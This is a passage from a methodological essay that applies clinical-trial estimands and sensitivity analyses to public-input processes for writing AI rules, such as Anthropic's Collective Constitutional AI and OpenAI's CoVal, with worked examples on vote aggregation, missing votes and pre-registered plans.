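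Fletcher and colleagues relay accounts from sponsors who had agreed on a primary estimand with a regulator, which then asked for a new one during its review and gave it priority over the prespecified one. Other sponsors say that regulators have requested a treatment policy strategy where the regulators' own clinical guidance called for a composite. The group doesn't name the trials or say how often this happens, and the accounts come from companies with an interest in the outcome. The group has asked ICH to state what role an estimand should have when a regulator proposes it after the results are in.

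## Can a public-input process say in advance what it is estimating?

Sponsors and regulators may disagree about which estimand a trial should have, but they share a format for writing one down. Collective-input processes have no agreed format. A developer could build one from the parts that ICH E9(R1) lists, most of which carry over easily, the exception being the comparison between two treatments.

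Other fields have already borrowed the idea. In 2021 the sociologists Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart argued in *What Is Your Estimand?* that every quantitative study should state its target in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. If a researcher says only that the aim is to find "the coefficient on education", readers don't know what question the model is meant to answer, so they can't judge whether it was a good way to answer it. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart define an estimand as a quantity defined for each person and a population over which to summarise it. The quantity can be a difference between two outcomes, as in a drug trial, or a simple fact about the person, such as whether she has a job. Her vote on how a chatbot should behave is also a simple fact about her, so a collective-input process can have an estimand even if it makes no comparison.

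### The parts, one by one

The table sets the painkiller trial beside Collective Constitutional AI and CoVal, the dataset of participants' criteria that OpenAI released in January 2026.

| Part | Painkiller trial | Collective Constitutional AI | CoVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and alternative | New drug, placebo | None | None |
| Population | Adults with moderate or severe knee arthritis | US adults who follow news about generative AI | People in 19 countries who read English |
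| Options | Not a separate part | Statements by researchers and participants | Ready-made criteria and participants' own |
| Variable | Pain from 0 to 10 at week twelve | Agree, disagree or pass | Rating from -10 to +10 |
| Summary | Difference between two averages | Group-aware consensus | Average rating, adjusted for the number of raters |

The population is hard to state. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to US adults, but they invited only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Many people had heard of ChatGPT without doing either, so the share of Americans who could pass the screen was probably well below the 58% who knew of ChatGPT, the figure the researchers relied on. The researchers could have named the screened group as their population and limited the result to that group,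 or named all US adults and stated the assumption that people who failed the screen would have voted like those who passed.

A description of what a public-input process is estimating needs a separate entry for the options people vote on. A drug sponsor knows the treatments and the endpoint before enrolling anyone, whereas participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote most of the statements during the vote. The researchers couldn't have listed those statements beforehand, but they could have written down the rule that produced them. They started with 21 seed statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution, and they had moderation criteria ready. Under those criteria they removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because training on a constitution can't give a model the ability to report anything. That was sensible, but it meant the process measured support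 only for rules that could serve as training instructions. Some participants may have wanted an AI that reports crimes, and the final ranking couldn't reflect that.

The variable depends on how people give their input. A vote records only which side someone is on, a ranking records the order of their preferences, and a rating is meant to record how strong those preferences are. The variable also depends on smaller choices, such as how to count a "pass". Group-aware consensus multiplies together the proportions of each group that agree, so a "pass" lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree". If 80% of each of two groups agree, the score is 0.64 whether the other 20% object or have no opinion. The score is therefore much more useful to a developer looking for rules with active support than to one looking for rules that hardly anyone opposes.

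### A level in place of a difference

Under FDA guidance, an estimand compares two treatments. A collective preference is a single level of agreement, such as 85%, with no second condition to compare it with.

Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes many errors. If every patient in the painkiller trial overstates her pain by one point, both averages rise by one point and the difference stays at 1.2. An opinion vote doesn't cancel errors this way. Suppose people agree a little too readily with any politely worded statement, so a rule with 80% real support in each of two groups records 86%. Its group-aware consensus would rise from 0.64 to 0.74, above the 2023 cut-off of 0.723.

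Huang and colleagues took the top of a ranking instead of fixing a threshold. This gave them some protection, because an error that raised agreement with every statement equally would not have changed the order. But such errors are rarely uniform. "AI should be respectful" probably attracts more automatic agreement than one of the seed statements, which said that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

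Single-arm drug trials also lack a comparison group, but doctors usually have some idea of how untreated patients fare and judge the result against that. It is hard to say what the equivalent baseline would be for an opinion about chatbots.

### Events partway through

A natural counterpart to an intercurrent event is something that happens after a participant starts answering and changes what her later answers mean or whether she gives them. She might leave early, ask a chatbot how to vote, or read a news story that changes her mind.

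The FDA's rules treat leaving a trial early as a source of missing data. Someone who closes the browser after 30 votes still has opinions about the other statements, but the analyst has no record of them. Such gaps were normal in the 2023 vote, where the votes collected would fill only about 14% of a table with a cell for every participant's vote on every statement.

Using a chatbot is a better fit, because the vote exists but may reflect the chatbot's answer about how chatbots should behave rather than the participant's. A news story also changes the meaning of every vote cast after it.

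In a hypothetical case, 600 people vote on the statement "The AI should refuse to discuss self-harm" and 60% agree. Newspapers then report that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself. Another 400 people vote over the following week, and 85% agree.

Under a treatment policy strategy, every vote counts as cast, and support is 70%. Under a hypothetical strategy, the analyst estimates what support would have been if the story had never appeared. That estimate would be 60%, assuming the late voters would otherwise have voted like the early ones. If the rule needs 65% to enter the constitution, it gets in under the treatment policy strategy but not under the hypothetical one.

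Neither strategy is obviously right. The 60% figure measures opinion before the public had heard about a real danger. The 70% figure depends on when people were recruited, since it would have been 75% if 400 people had voted before the story and 600 after it. A developer might do better to define the target as opinion after the story and ask the early voters again. The problem would be smaller in a randomised trial, because patients in both arms would have seen the same news.

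The treatment policy strategy is also defensible when voters use chatbots, because people consult chatbots about other decisions too. A hypothetical strategy would estimate the vote the person would have cast without the chatbot. The composite strategy counts an event as a bad outcome, so it is hard to apply to votes, where neither "agree" nor "disagree" is a bad outcome.

### An estimand for Collective Constitutional AI

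Before recruiting anyone in 2023, the researchers could have written something like this:

> The population is US adults who have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The options are all statements from researchers or participants that meet the attached moderation criteria. The variable is whether a person would vote "agree" if shown the statement; a "pass" counts as not agreeing. The summary for each statement is the product of its agreement rates in the opinion groups that the Polis method would find if everyone in the population voted on every statement. Votes count as cast, even if the participant consulted a chatbot or saw relevant news during the process.

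The clause about everyone voting on every statement separates the estimand from the estimator. The researchers had incomplete votes from about a thousand people, and their clustering program found two groups. With complete votes from the whole population, the same program might have drawn the boundary elsewhere or found three groups. The two groups found in 2023 are therefore an estimate, although readers could easily mistake them for a fact about the American public.

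The researchers would also have needed a decision rule for turning scores into a constitution, such as "take the highest-scoring statements until they contain 95 distinct ideas". This rule isn't part of the estimand, much as a trial's 0.05 threshold isn't part of the drug's effect.

Huang and colleagues describe the moderation criteria as set in advance. They don't say this about the aggregation rule or the cut-off, which they present as decisions about what to do with the statements after the vote. They could have fixed the target of 95 ideas earlier, because the ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution could already be counted. But nobody could have known before the vote that 95 ideas would correspond to a score of 0.723. It was also unclear how many opinion groups the program would find, and the meaning of any fixed score depends on that number.

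The researchers also had to wait until after the votes to merge similar statements, and the merging affected how much emphasis each subject received. They combined six statements about harm into three and three statements about disability into one. Every principle carried equal weight in training, so harm had the weight of three principles and disability had the weight of one. A written rule on when two statements express the same idea would have left less to judgment, though it would not have settled every case.

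Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers adjusted these choices to get a constitution they liked. They used a numerical score, worked independently and changed the wording as little as possible to limit their own influence. Readers still have to trust their account of the order of events. Drug sponsors put their plans in writing beforehand so that this kind of trust isn't needed.

### When the majority and the mean disagree

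The summary is the part of the estimand most likely to decide the answer. Suppose 100 people use CoVal's scale to rate the criterion "The response should include a joke" for a prompt about a family funeral. A positive rating means the response should do this, a negative rating means it should avoid it, and the size of the rating shows how much the person cares. Sixty people mildly like the idea and rate it +2, while the other forty hate it and rate it -8.

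The mean is (60 × 2 − 40 × 8) / 100 = −2. Other summaries of the same ratings give different answers.

| Summary | Result | Verdict on the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a positive rating | 60% | For |
| Median (the middle rating) | +2 | For |
| Mean | -2 | Against |
| Group-aware consensus, if each camp is its own group | 1 × 0 = 0 | Lowest possible score |
| Group-aware consensus, if both groups split 60 to 40 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Low score |

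More data would not bring these into agreement. If a million participants divided the same way, the majority would still favor the joke and the mean would still be -2.

There is a good case for the mean here, since the joke would please most people slightly and upset a large minority badly. But taking the mean assumes that one person's -8 counts for as much as four other people's +2, and people use rating scales differently. If the sixty had expressed the same mild approval as +6, the mean would have been +0.4. The mean becomes positive once the majority's average rating passes about 5.3. Taking the mean also gives participants a reason to exaggerate. A participant who knows the rule can move the result further by answering -10 when she feels -4, whereas exaggerating would not change a majority count. Those are reasons to prefer a count, but a count ignores how badly the result affects the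 losing side.

A developer could reasonably choose either the share or the mean. The share is the right summary if the aim is a rule that most people favour, while the mean is better if the aim is the least total annoyance. Group-aware consensus suits Huang and colleagues' aim of avoiding rules that one group strongly rejects, though they couldn't have learned from votes how much each principle mattered to people.

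### What CoVal's score estimates

In CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues chose a version of the mean. Each participant rated six ready-made criteria for a prompt. Participants could also add their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has only its author's rating.

To score a model's response against the full set of criteria, the team finds which ones the response satisfies. Each satisfied criterion contributes its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The team adds up these contributions and divides by the highest possible total. A model's overall score is its average across prompts.

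An invented prompt with three criteria shows the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution if satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence | +5 | 16 | 5 × 2 = +10 |
| Takes one side | -4 | 16 | -4 × 2 = -8 |
| Gives a historical example (added by a participant) | +10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = +10 |

The best response cites evidence, gives the example and takes no side, which earns 20 points. A response that cites evidence and takes one side, without the example, scores (10 − 8) / 20 = 0.1. It would score 0.5 if it took no side.

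One participant's wish for a historical example carries as much weight as sixteen people's shared view about evidence. Hitzig and colleagues used the fourth root to give widely rated criteria more weight, with diminishing returns. A square root would also do that, but the evidence criterion would then count twice as much as the example. They don't claim their formula is the best one, and they released the ratings partly so that others could try alternatives.

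It is hard to say what population quantity the full score estimates, because a larger study under CoVal's rule changes the quantity being estimated, whereas a larger drug trial estimates the same effect more precisely. If 32 people had rated the criterion about evidence, its contribution would have risen from 10 to about 11.9, even with the same mean, while the participant's own criterion would have stayed at 10. More participants would also have added more criteria. The score is therefore best understood as a description of how far a response does what the participants in this particular study asked for, weighted by how strongly they felt on average and by how many of them happened to rate each criterion.

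The funeral joke, with 100 raters and a mean of -2, would contribute about -6.3, so a response that did what 60 of the 100 raters wanted would lose points for doing so.

The shorter version, CoVal-core, has a simpler score: the proportion of its criteria that a response satisfies. The team makes its choices earlier, when it rewrites every criterion to have a positive weight, merges duplicates and selects the highest-rated criteria that don't conflict. About 95% of prompts end up with four criteria. The funeral criterion would become an instruction to avoid jokes, with a rating of +2 that doesn't show that the majority took the other side. It would probably rank too low to be selected, but each of the four selected criteria counts for a quarter of the score, however divided people were about it.

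Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that no single way of aggregating preferences is correct, that diagnosis, comparison and training may each need a different one, and that a low score can reflect a divided crowd rather than a bad model. For contested prompts, they recommend reporting results under alternative weightings or for separate subgroups. Defining an estimand would go further, because those running the process would have to name the use first and then choose a weighting to fit it.

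### The same reversal in political science

Political scientists have been arguing about a similar reversal for several years. In a conjoint experiment, a researcher shows people pairs of invented candidates whose gender, party and other traits a computer has set at random, and asks which candidate they would vote for. The usual result is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a trait A that is either present (1) or absent (0), alongside other traits B and C, the definition is

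AMCE = E{ Y([1, B, C], [A′, B′, C′]) − Y([0, B, C], [A′, B′, C′]) }

Y equals 1 if a respondent picks the first candidate of the pair and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over respondents and the random traits. If A is being a woman, the AMCE is the average change in a candidate's chance of being picked when the candidate is a woman rather than a man.

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that a trait can have a positive AMCE even when most people prefer its absence and every respondent is rational. Researchers often read a positive AMCE as a sign that most people prefer the trait. *Discussion* (Imai, 2020), a set of slides for a conference session on the controversy, reproduces one of the paper's examples, which has five voters.

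| Rank | Voters 1 to 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Within each party, three of the five voters prefer the man. But if every voter compared every possible pair, the women would win 16 of their 30 comparisons and the men 14 of theirs, so the AMCE favours women. This happens because the three voters who prefer men place the man only one rank above the woman of the same party, while the other two place the woman two ranks above the man. As with the funeral joke, a smaller group with stronger preferences outweighs a larger one. The voters are invented, so the example proves that the reversal can happen, but not that it happens often.

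Counting wins in this way is a Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it. When Hitzig and colleagues checked CoVal against people's rankings of responses, they averaged each response's position across participants, which is equivalent to a Borda count.

Defenders of the AMCE accept the mathematics but reject the complaint. They point out that the AMCE equals the average effect of a trait on a candidate's share of the vote, whatever form people's preferences take. They also think it is right to count how strong those preferences are. Most voters are right-handed and might, all else being equal, prefer a right-handed candidate, but hardly anyone would change a vote over it. Counting how many voters prefer each type of candidate would make handedness look decisive, while the AMCE would be close to zero. The defenders also reviewed 82 articles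 on voting to show that election researchers want to know about vote share, and found that 87% used it or its individual equivalent as a key outcome.

That review left out conjoint studies. Another review, of conjoint studies, found that none was purely about what gets a candidate selected and that most were about people's preferences for their own sake. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the right quantity depends on which of these two purposes a study has. This seems the best reading of the dispute, since the AMCE is a sound answer to a question about vote share but many people used it to answer a different question.

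Some of them could not have answered that question with the data they had. The AMCE's defenders calculate that, with eight two-way traits, there are about 16,000 possible contests between a woman and a man. A typical study, with 1,000 people making 20 choices each, collects little more than one answer per contest. They conclude that a researcher could still use a statistical model to estimate a candidate's chance of winning, but could not use a dataset of the usual size to find out what fraction of voters prefer a given trait.

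Developers face a similar limit when they choose how participants will answer. OpenAI can turn CoVal's ratings into votes by counting how many are positive, but Anthropic's 2023 votes don't show how strongly people felt. If Anthropic later decided that this should count, it would have to ask people again.

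## Which sensitivity analyses could be fixed in advance for public input?

Anthropic can't learn from its 2023 votes how strongly people felt, but its researchers could redo almost everything they did after the voting closed. They could regroup the participants, handle missing votes differently or ask someone else to merge the duplicates, and see whether they get the same rules. Most of these checks need no new data, and a developer could write down nearly all of them before the first participant logs on.

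Under ICH E9(R1), a re-run counts as a sensitivity analysis only if it keeps the estimand of the main analysis, so each process needs an estimand before anyone can tell which checks qualify. For Collective Constitutional AI, a suitable estimand is the group-aware consensus that each statement would have if the whole population voted on every statement. For OpenAI's 2025 study, it could be the rate at which people's rankings agree with the Model Spec as its authors meant it. For CoVal, it could be a response's score on all the usable criteria.

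| Decision | What the researchers did | Alternative | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion groups | Used the two that Polis found | Run the grouping afresh on the final votes | Sensitivity |
| Opinion groups | Used the two that Polis found | Group people by age, race or party | Supplementary |
| Missing votes | Estimated agreement from the votes cast | Assume that non-voters agree less | Sensitivity |
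| Formula | Multiplied the groups' agreement rates | Take the lowest group's rate | Supplementary |
| Cut-off | Stopped at 95 ideas | Stop at 80 ideas | Neither |
| Merging | Three people agreed on the duplicates | Give the same rule to another team | Sensitivity |
| Rewording | Wrote "Choose the response that..." | Use another faithful wording | Sensitivity, for the effect on the model |
| Ranking model (OpenAI) | Used GPT-5 Thinking | Use a different model | Sensitivity |
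| Cleaning (CoVal) | Removed unusable criteria with language models | Use other models, or people | Sensitivity |

The cut-off fits neither label. Moving it changes which scores are good enough but not the scores themselves, as if a regulator demanded a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. It still needs a check because it affects how long the constitution is. Huang and colleagues set it to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which was 95, and had 75 principles after merging and rewording. The existing constitution had 58 principles, so if they had matched that number instead, an option they mention, the public's constitution would have been 17 principles shorter.

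Changing the formula is a clearer case. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranks responses by the lowest agreement in any group, with groups defined by traits such as age, religion and political party. Suppose one statement has 98% support in group A and 75% in group B, while another has 84% in both. Their group-aware consensus scores are 0.735 and 0.706, so only the first clears the 2023 cut-off of 0.723. Ranking them by their lowest support in any group reverses the order. That reversal wouldn't show that the 2023 result was fragile, because the two formulas define consensus differently.

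Even so, readers need to know which formula the researchers used, and the published accounts differ slightly. Anthropic's 2023 announcement describes keeping statements that passed a consensus threshold within both groups. Taken literally, that means a separate test for each group, and an 85% threshold in each would exclude the statement with 98% and 75% support. The announcement may be loosely worded, but writing the formula down beforehand would have removed the doubt.

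### Groups that depend on the order of events

Polis recalculates its opinion groups continuously while people vote, and each calculation starts from the result of the last one. The groups it reports at the end therefore depend partly on the order in which votes came in. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) took data from 119 Polis conversations and recomputed the number of groups from the final votes, keeping the platform's other settings. The new number matched the reported one in 70 of the 112 conversations where he could compare them. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine.

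Gelauff claims only that his numbers differ, not that they are better. He also couldn't reconstruct who belonged to which group, because the exported files keep only the final state of the calculation. Huang and colleagues published their code and calculations, which may make their two groups easier to rebuild. The program always chooses two to five groups, so it would have found at least two even if Americans had not been divided at all. Finding two is therefore weak evidence that they were divided into two camps.

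An extra group can push a statement below a fixed cut-off without anyone changing a vote, because the score multiplies the levels of support in each group. A statement with 92% support in group A and 84% in group B scores 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.773. If a new run splits group A into two halves with 95% and 89% support, the score falls to 0.95 × 0.89 × 0.84 = 0.710. But the other statements' scores would fall too, and the researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas, so a general drop in scores might not change the selection. The planned analysis should therefore count how many ideas enter or leave the constitution.

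Re-running the grouping on the final votes is a sensitivity analysis because the estimand refers to the groups that would be found from complete votes, and both runs estimate those groups. Grouping people by race or party would change the estimand. Outsiders probably couldn't group the 2023 data that way, because the researchers kept demographic information out of their analysis, partly to protect privacy.

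### Votes that nobody cast

Missing votes are the closest match to ordinary trial practice. In 2023, participants cast at most 14% of possible votes. The true share may be lower because some of the votes counted may have gone to statements that the moderators later removed. Such gaps are normal on Polis. Gelauff found that in conversations that keep admitting new statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of the available statements.

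Trial data are often missing for reasons connected with the patient's health. On Polis, most votes are missing because the software never showed the participant that statement. Participants can't pick the next statement, so people with a particular opinion had little chance to avoid one, but the votes still don't come from a random sample of participants. If half the participants cast 60 votes each and the other half cast 16, the average is 38, as it was in 2023, and the more active half supplies 79% of the votes. If the more active participants are also more favourable towards AI rules, every statement looks more popular than it is.

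The software also shows some statements far more often than others. Gelauff derived the weighting from the platform's code:

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes a statement has received, and *E* is its distance from the centre of the opinion map. *a* and *p* are its shares of "agree" and "pass" votes, adjusted so that each starts at one half when there are no votes. The last factor raises the priority of new statements. After ten votes, a statement with which everyone agreed has 121 times the priority of one with which everyone disagreed, if both are equally far from the centre. Early passes lower priority even more. If the first five votes are all passes, a statement has about 1/1,300 of the priority it would have had with five agreements.

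Polis was meant to use this weighting from 2018, and Huang and colleagues don't mention changing it in their modified version. If they kept it, popular statements probably received more votes than average, so the scores near the top of the ranking are more certain than one would expect from the 14%, while those at the bottom are less certain. A good but confusingly phrased statement could have been shown less often after a few early passes and never recovered.

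A tipping-point analysis can show how much the missing votes matter for one statement. In an invented example, 92% of group A agrees with the statement. Group B has 300 members, but only 50 voted, and 42 of those (84%) agreed. The raw proportions give a score of 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.773, which is above the cut-off of 0.723.

To stay above the cut-off, the statement needs support from 0.723 / 0.92 = 78.6% of group B, or 236 of its 300 members. Of these, 42 are known supporters, so the other 194 must come from the 250 members who did not vote. Among the voters, 84% agreed with the statement. It falls below the cut-off if fewer than about 77.5% of the non-voters agree.

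| Agreement among the 250 non-voters | Agreement in all of group B | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (same as the voters) | 84% | 0.773 | Yes |
| 80% | 80.7% | 0.742 | Yes |
| 77.6% (194 people) | 78.7% | 0.724 | Yes |
| 77.2% (193 people) | 78.3% | 0.721 | No |
| 70% | 72.3% | 0.665 | No |

The margin is only about six and a half percentage points. In the drug trial with ten missing patients in each arm, the result changed only if the missing patients were extremely different from the others, but a fairly ordinary difference between keen and reluctant voters would be enough to change the result here. Chance alone might also change it, because the 95% confidence interval for 42 out of 50 runs from about 71% to 92%.

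The example also treats group A's 92% as certain, although most of group A would not have voted on the statement either. Suppose group A has 702 members and 90 voted. If non-voters in both groups are less favourable than voters by the same amount, a difference of about 3.4 points takes the score below the cut-off.

A uniform difference of that kind across all 275 statements would do little harm, because the researchers selected from the top of a ranking and most of the ranking would stay the same. A difference that is larger for some statements than for others could change which ones were selected. Analysts can partly test for this by comparing how people who cast many votes and people who cast few voted on each statement, but they can't know how people who left early would have voted on the statements they never saw.

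Another sensitivity analysis would replace the missing votes with predictions. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) does this for Polis data with matrix factorization, which describes each person and each statement by a few numbers and combines them to predict the missing votes. The method assumes that someone who voted like certain people on 38 statements would have voted like them on the others. This is less crude than assuming that non-voters resemble voters in general, but it still fails if people left for reasons that can't be inferred from their recorded votes.

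Some assumptions have little effect on the result. Polis automatically records an "agree" vote from whoever submits a statement. Gelauff predicted submitters' opinions from their other votes and found that, for 18.5% of the participants' statements he could score, the submitter would probably have disagreed, possibly because people submit some statements to see what others think of them. But if one of the 42 supporters in group B submitted the statement, removing that vote leaves 41 of 49, and agreement falls only from 84% to 83.7%.

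### Merging and rewording

Merging duplicate statements, which affects each subject's weight in training, also left room for judgment. Huang and colleagues turned thirteen statements about honesty and reliability into eight principles, but ten statements about objectivity into four. "The AI should not lie" and "The AI should never provide misinformation" stayed separate principles, though another team might well have combined them. The paper doesn't report how often the three people who did the merging disagreed at first. One entry is also garbled, because the principle on accepting all kinds of people is listed as a merger of three statements, but the two statements printed beside it are about asking users for clarification.

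Having a second team apply the same rule would be a sensitivity analysis. The team could work from the full list of statements with the scores hidden, so that nobody could split a favourite subject into several principles or combine an unwelcome one into a single principle. Drug sponsors similarly add analyses while a trial is still blinded. The plan would also have to specify how to score a merged statement, for example by averaging the scores of its parts. Giving more weight to ideas that many people submitted independently would be a supplementary analysis, because it would replace the aim of counting each idea once.

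Rewording a rule can change its meaning more than it first appears to. A simple answer and a slightly simpler one both satisfy the rule "The AI should be easily understandable", but "Choose the response that is most easily understandable" always favours the simpler one, even if it leaves something out. The public's constitution also includes "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's existing constitution wrote one. Whoever proposed the rule may have been thinking of menacing AI and had no objection to scary fiction.

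As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a re-analysis of the 2023 votes that varies these choices. *C3AI* (2025) includes the public's statements in a collection of 495 items from five sources and rewrites some of them as principles. This gives researchers another set of wordings to compare, but it doesn't test the selection because it doesn't use the votes.

### The choice of ranking model

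OpenAI published agreement figures only for the GPT-5 Thinking version of its Model Spec Ranker. It warned that the results can change with the underlying model, and it called for research on how they vary and whether some models' readings favour particular perspectives. The same model also graded each conversation's relevance to each section of the Spec from 1 to 5, and the agreement figures for the sections include only conversations that it graded 5. Swapping the model in both roles could therefore change both the rankings and the set of conversations behind the section figures, so a careful analyst would swap it in one role at a time.

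The automated method also used the ranker to decide which proposed amendments to keep, so a ranker's misreading can change the document. Suppose the ranker interprets a sentence in the Spec as permitting one-sided essays, while the participants prefer balanced ones. The automated method adds an instruction to write balanced essays, agreement rises, and the proposal passes. A different ranker might have interpreted the original sentence as already containing that instruction, in which case there was nothing to fix. The company's comparison of two versions of its automated method can't detect this problem, because both used the same ranker.

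A plan could name two or three rankers from different developers and require that a proposal improve agreement under each. Models trained on similar data might still share a misreading, so people should check a sample. OpenAI says its internal reviewers could supply the intended interpretation of the Spec, but not for the hundreds of thousands of rankings the automated method needed. They could check 200 randomly chosen comparisons. If the ranker agreed with them on 80% of those, the 95% margin of error would be about five or six points, which is precise enough to reveal a badly mistaken ranker.

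### Cleaning and condensing in CoVal

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, self-contradictory or too subjective to apply. Some cases are easy, such as when a participant wrote only "+1". Deciding what is too subjective is harder, because two models could draw the line in quite different places. The team doesn't report how many criteria it started with, so readers can't tell how much of what people wrote the models removed. It acknowledges that these decisions can reflect the models' idiosyncrasies, so it wants sensitivity analyses of the decisions.

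It has also published something close to a check on the condensing. In the follow-up study, CoVal-full and the shorter CoVal-core put pairs of responses in the same order about 90% of the time. They matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% and 76% of pairs, respectively. By the ICH test, this is a supplementary analysis because the two scores measure different things.

The agreement is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. It covered 140 of the 986 prompts, and one of the three responses to each prompt was a rewrite designed to satisfy additional criteria from the full version. Such a response would tend to do better on both scores. On the original study's responses, which had not been rewritten, the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core matched it on 58%.

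Hitzig and colleagues also suggest removing a criterion that some people find inappropriate and checking whether the models' ranking holds. Their example is a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Thinking's response met all four core criteria, while the chat version of GPT-5 missed two: encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, and supplying conversation starters with a short script. If an analyst drops the criterion about love, GPT-5 Thinking still leads, meeting all three remaining criteria while the chat version meets two. Only dropping both missed criteria produces a tie. This is another supplementary analysis, because it changes what counts as a good response, but it takes a minute and shows which criteria produce the lead.

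### When the check needs a retrained model

Re-analysis can show that a constitution would contain different principles, but not whether anyone talking to the model would notice. Finding that out requires training another model, which costs far more. Researchers have published little evidence on how large the effects might be.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested how annotators' instructions and tools affect a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot towards higher scores. The annotators compared pairs of responses to produce the reward model's training data. The same annotators labelled three similar datasets under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a task description, and most when they could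 also use search engines and language models.

The experiment supports the view that annotation design matters, but its evidence on instructions alone is weak. The guidelines added 0.7 points, while the three datasets had differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier comparison. The annotators also received the guidelines together with other information about each task, so the guidelines may not account for the whole gain. And the benchmarks measure whether judgments improved, whereas people running a collective-input process mostly need to know whether different instructions would have produced different rules.

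*AIR* (2025) varies the language model that labels the data, or the scoring method, and then trains the same base model on 30,000 pairs of responses with the same simple procedure each time. Keeping the training fixed makes it easier to trace a difference in performance to the labels. A developer could use this design to compare two versions of a constitution.

Collective Constitutional AI compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's existing constitution, and its results suggest that small changes to a constitution would be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues estimate that the two constitutions shared only about half their concepts. Yet the two models scored 72.3% and 72.4% on a broad test of knowledge, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. The differences appeared in measures closer to the content of the rules, such as social bias and answers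 to contentious questions. Replacing three principles near the cut-off should affect the general benchmarks even less, so the check needs prompts written to bring out those principles.

It also needs repeated training runs, because with only one run on each constitution, as in 2023, nobody can tell how much two models trained on the same constitution would differ by chance.

Asking people to compare the documents would cost less than retraining. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) showed 51 people two constitutions, produced by different algorithms, and asked which they would prefer for themselves and for governing AI across the US population. Another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing the full documents. If participants can't tell a constitution from its re-analysed version, or don't care which one a developer uses, retraining is probably unnecessary.

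### A plan that a developer could write beforehand

The plan below covers the main choices in both companies' processes. Its thresholds are only illustrations. A developer would have to defend its own thresholds and should set them before seeing the results, because a team that hopes to find no difference can dismiss almost any difference as negligible.

| Assumption | Alternative | What counts as a changed result | What it needs |
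|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voters agree as often as voters | Lower their agreement, one group at a time and then in both | A selected statement drops out when non-voters are within 5 points of voters | Re-analysis |
| The reported groups match the final votes | Run the grouping afresh | More than 5 of the 95 ideas change | Re-analysis |
| The merging follows the written rule | A second team merges with the scores hidden | Any subject gains or loses more than 2 principles | Re-analysis, with new human judgments |
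| The wording keeps the participants' meaning | A second writer rewords the statements | Answers differ more than between two runs on the same wording | Retrained models |
| The ranker reads the Spec as intended | Two other rankers and a sample ranked by staff | A proposed amendment no longer improves agreement | Re-analysis, with new model runs |
| The cleaning removes only unusable criteria | Another model, with people checking a sample | A core criterion changes in more than 1 prompt in 10 | Re-analysis, with new model runs |

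The plan changes one assumption at a time, as the FDA advises. Testing every combination of six assumptions with two settings each would produce 64 results, too many for most readers to learn much from. One combination is worth adding for Collective Constitutional AI, because filling in the missing votes could change the groups that the program finds. The developer would report the supplementary analyses separately, including any that used a different formula, and would label any analysis it added after seeing the results as post hoc.

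Some decisions are hard to specify in advance. In OpenAI's slower method, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and nobody can predict what a thoughtful reader will notice. OpenAI could still specify beforehand how it will test the drafts. It used a reasoning model to judge whether the participants' written reasons supported each amendment, and a second model or a group of people could repeat that check.

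### Are these studies too exploratory for a plan?

Developers can fairly object that drug regulators expect this much planning only of confirmatory studies. The FDA doesn't require a sponsor to document an estimand for every exploratory objective. OpenAI called its 2025 study an early-stage experiment, and Hitzig and colleagues describe CoVal as experimental too. A team trying a method for the first time learns things it could not have planned for. In their pilots, Huang and colleagues found that participants who saw no example statements were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise. Their process would have been worse if they had fixed every detail before those pilots.

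But whether a study counts as exploratory should depend on what the developer does with the result. The FDA expects planned sensitivity analyses for the estimands that will matter to its decisions and to a drug's label. OpenAI's experiment was early-stage, but it led to changes in the document that guides the training of its models. Anthropic's partner in the 2023 experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), said at the launch that it wanted such processes incorporated into foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. CIP's *Community Models* now offers any group a web tool for writing a constitution, with votes on Polis and group-aware consensus to pick the winners, so the method is no longer a first attempt.

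The study only suggested amendments, and OpenAI's reviewers made the decisions. A bad proposal therefore mattered less, because the reviewers could reject it. They would be better able to do so if they knew which proposals held up only under GPT-5 Thinking's reading of the Spec.

A team can experiment freely in a pilot, write the plan when the pilot ends, and then open the main vote. Even a study that skips this step can run the re-analyses afterwards and label them post hoc, which takes little work once the data are in order. Retraining is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for public input that will shape a widely used model.

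## What does a fragility index measure, and does it work for votes?

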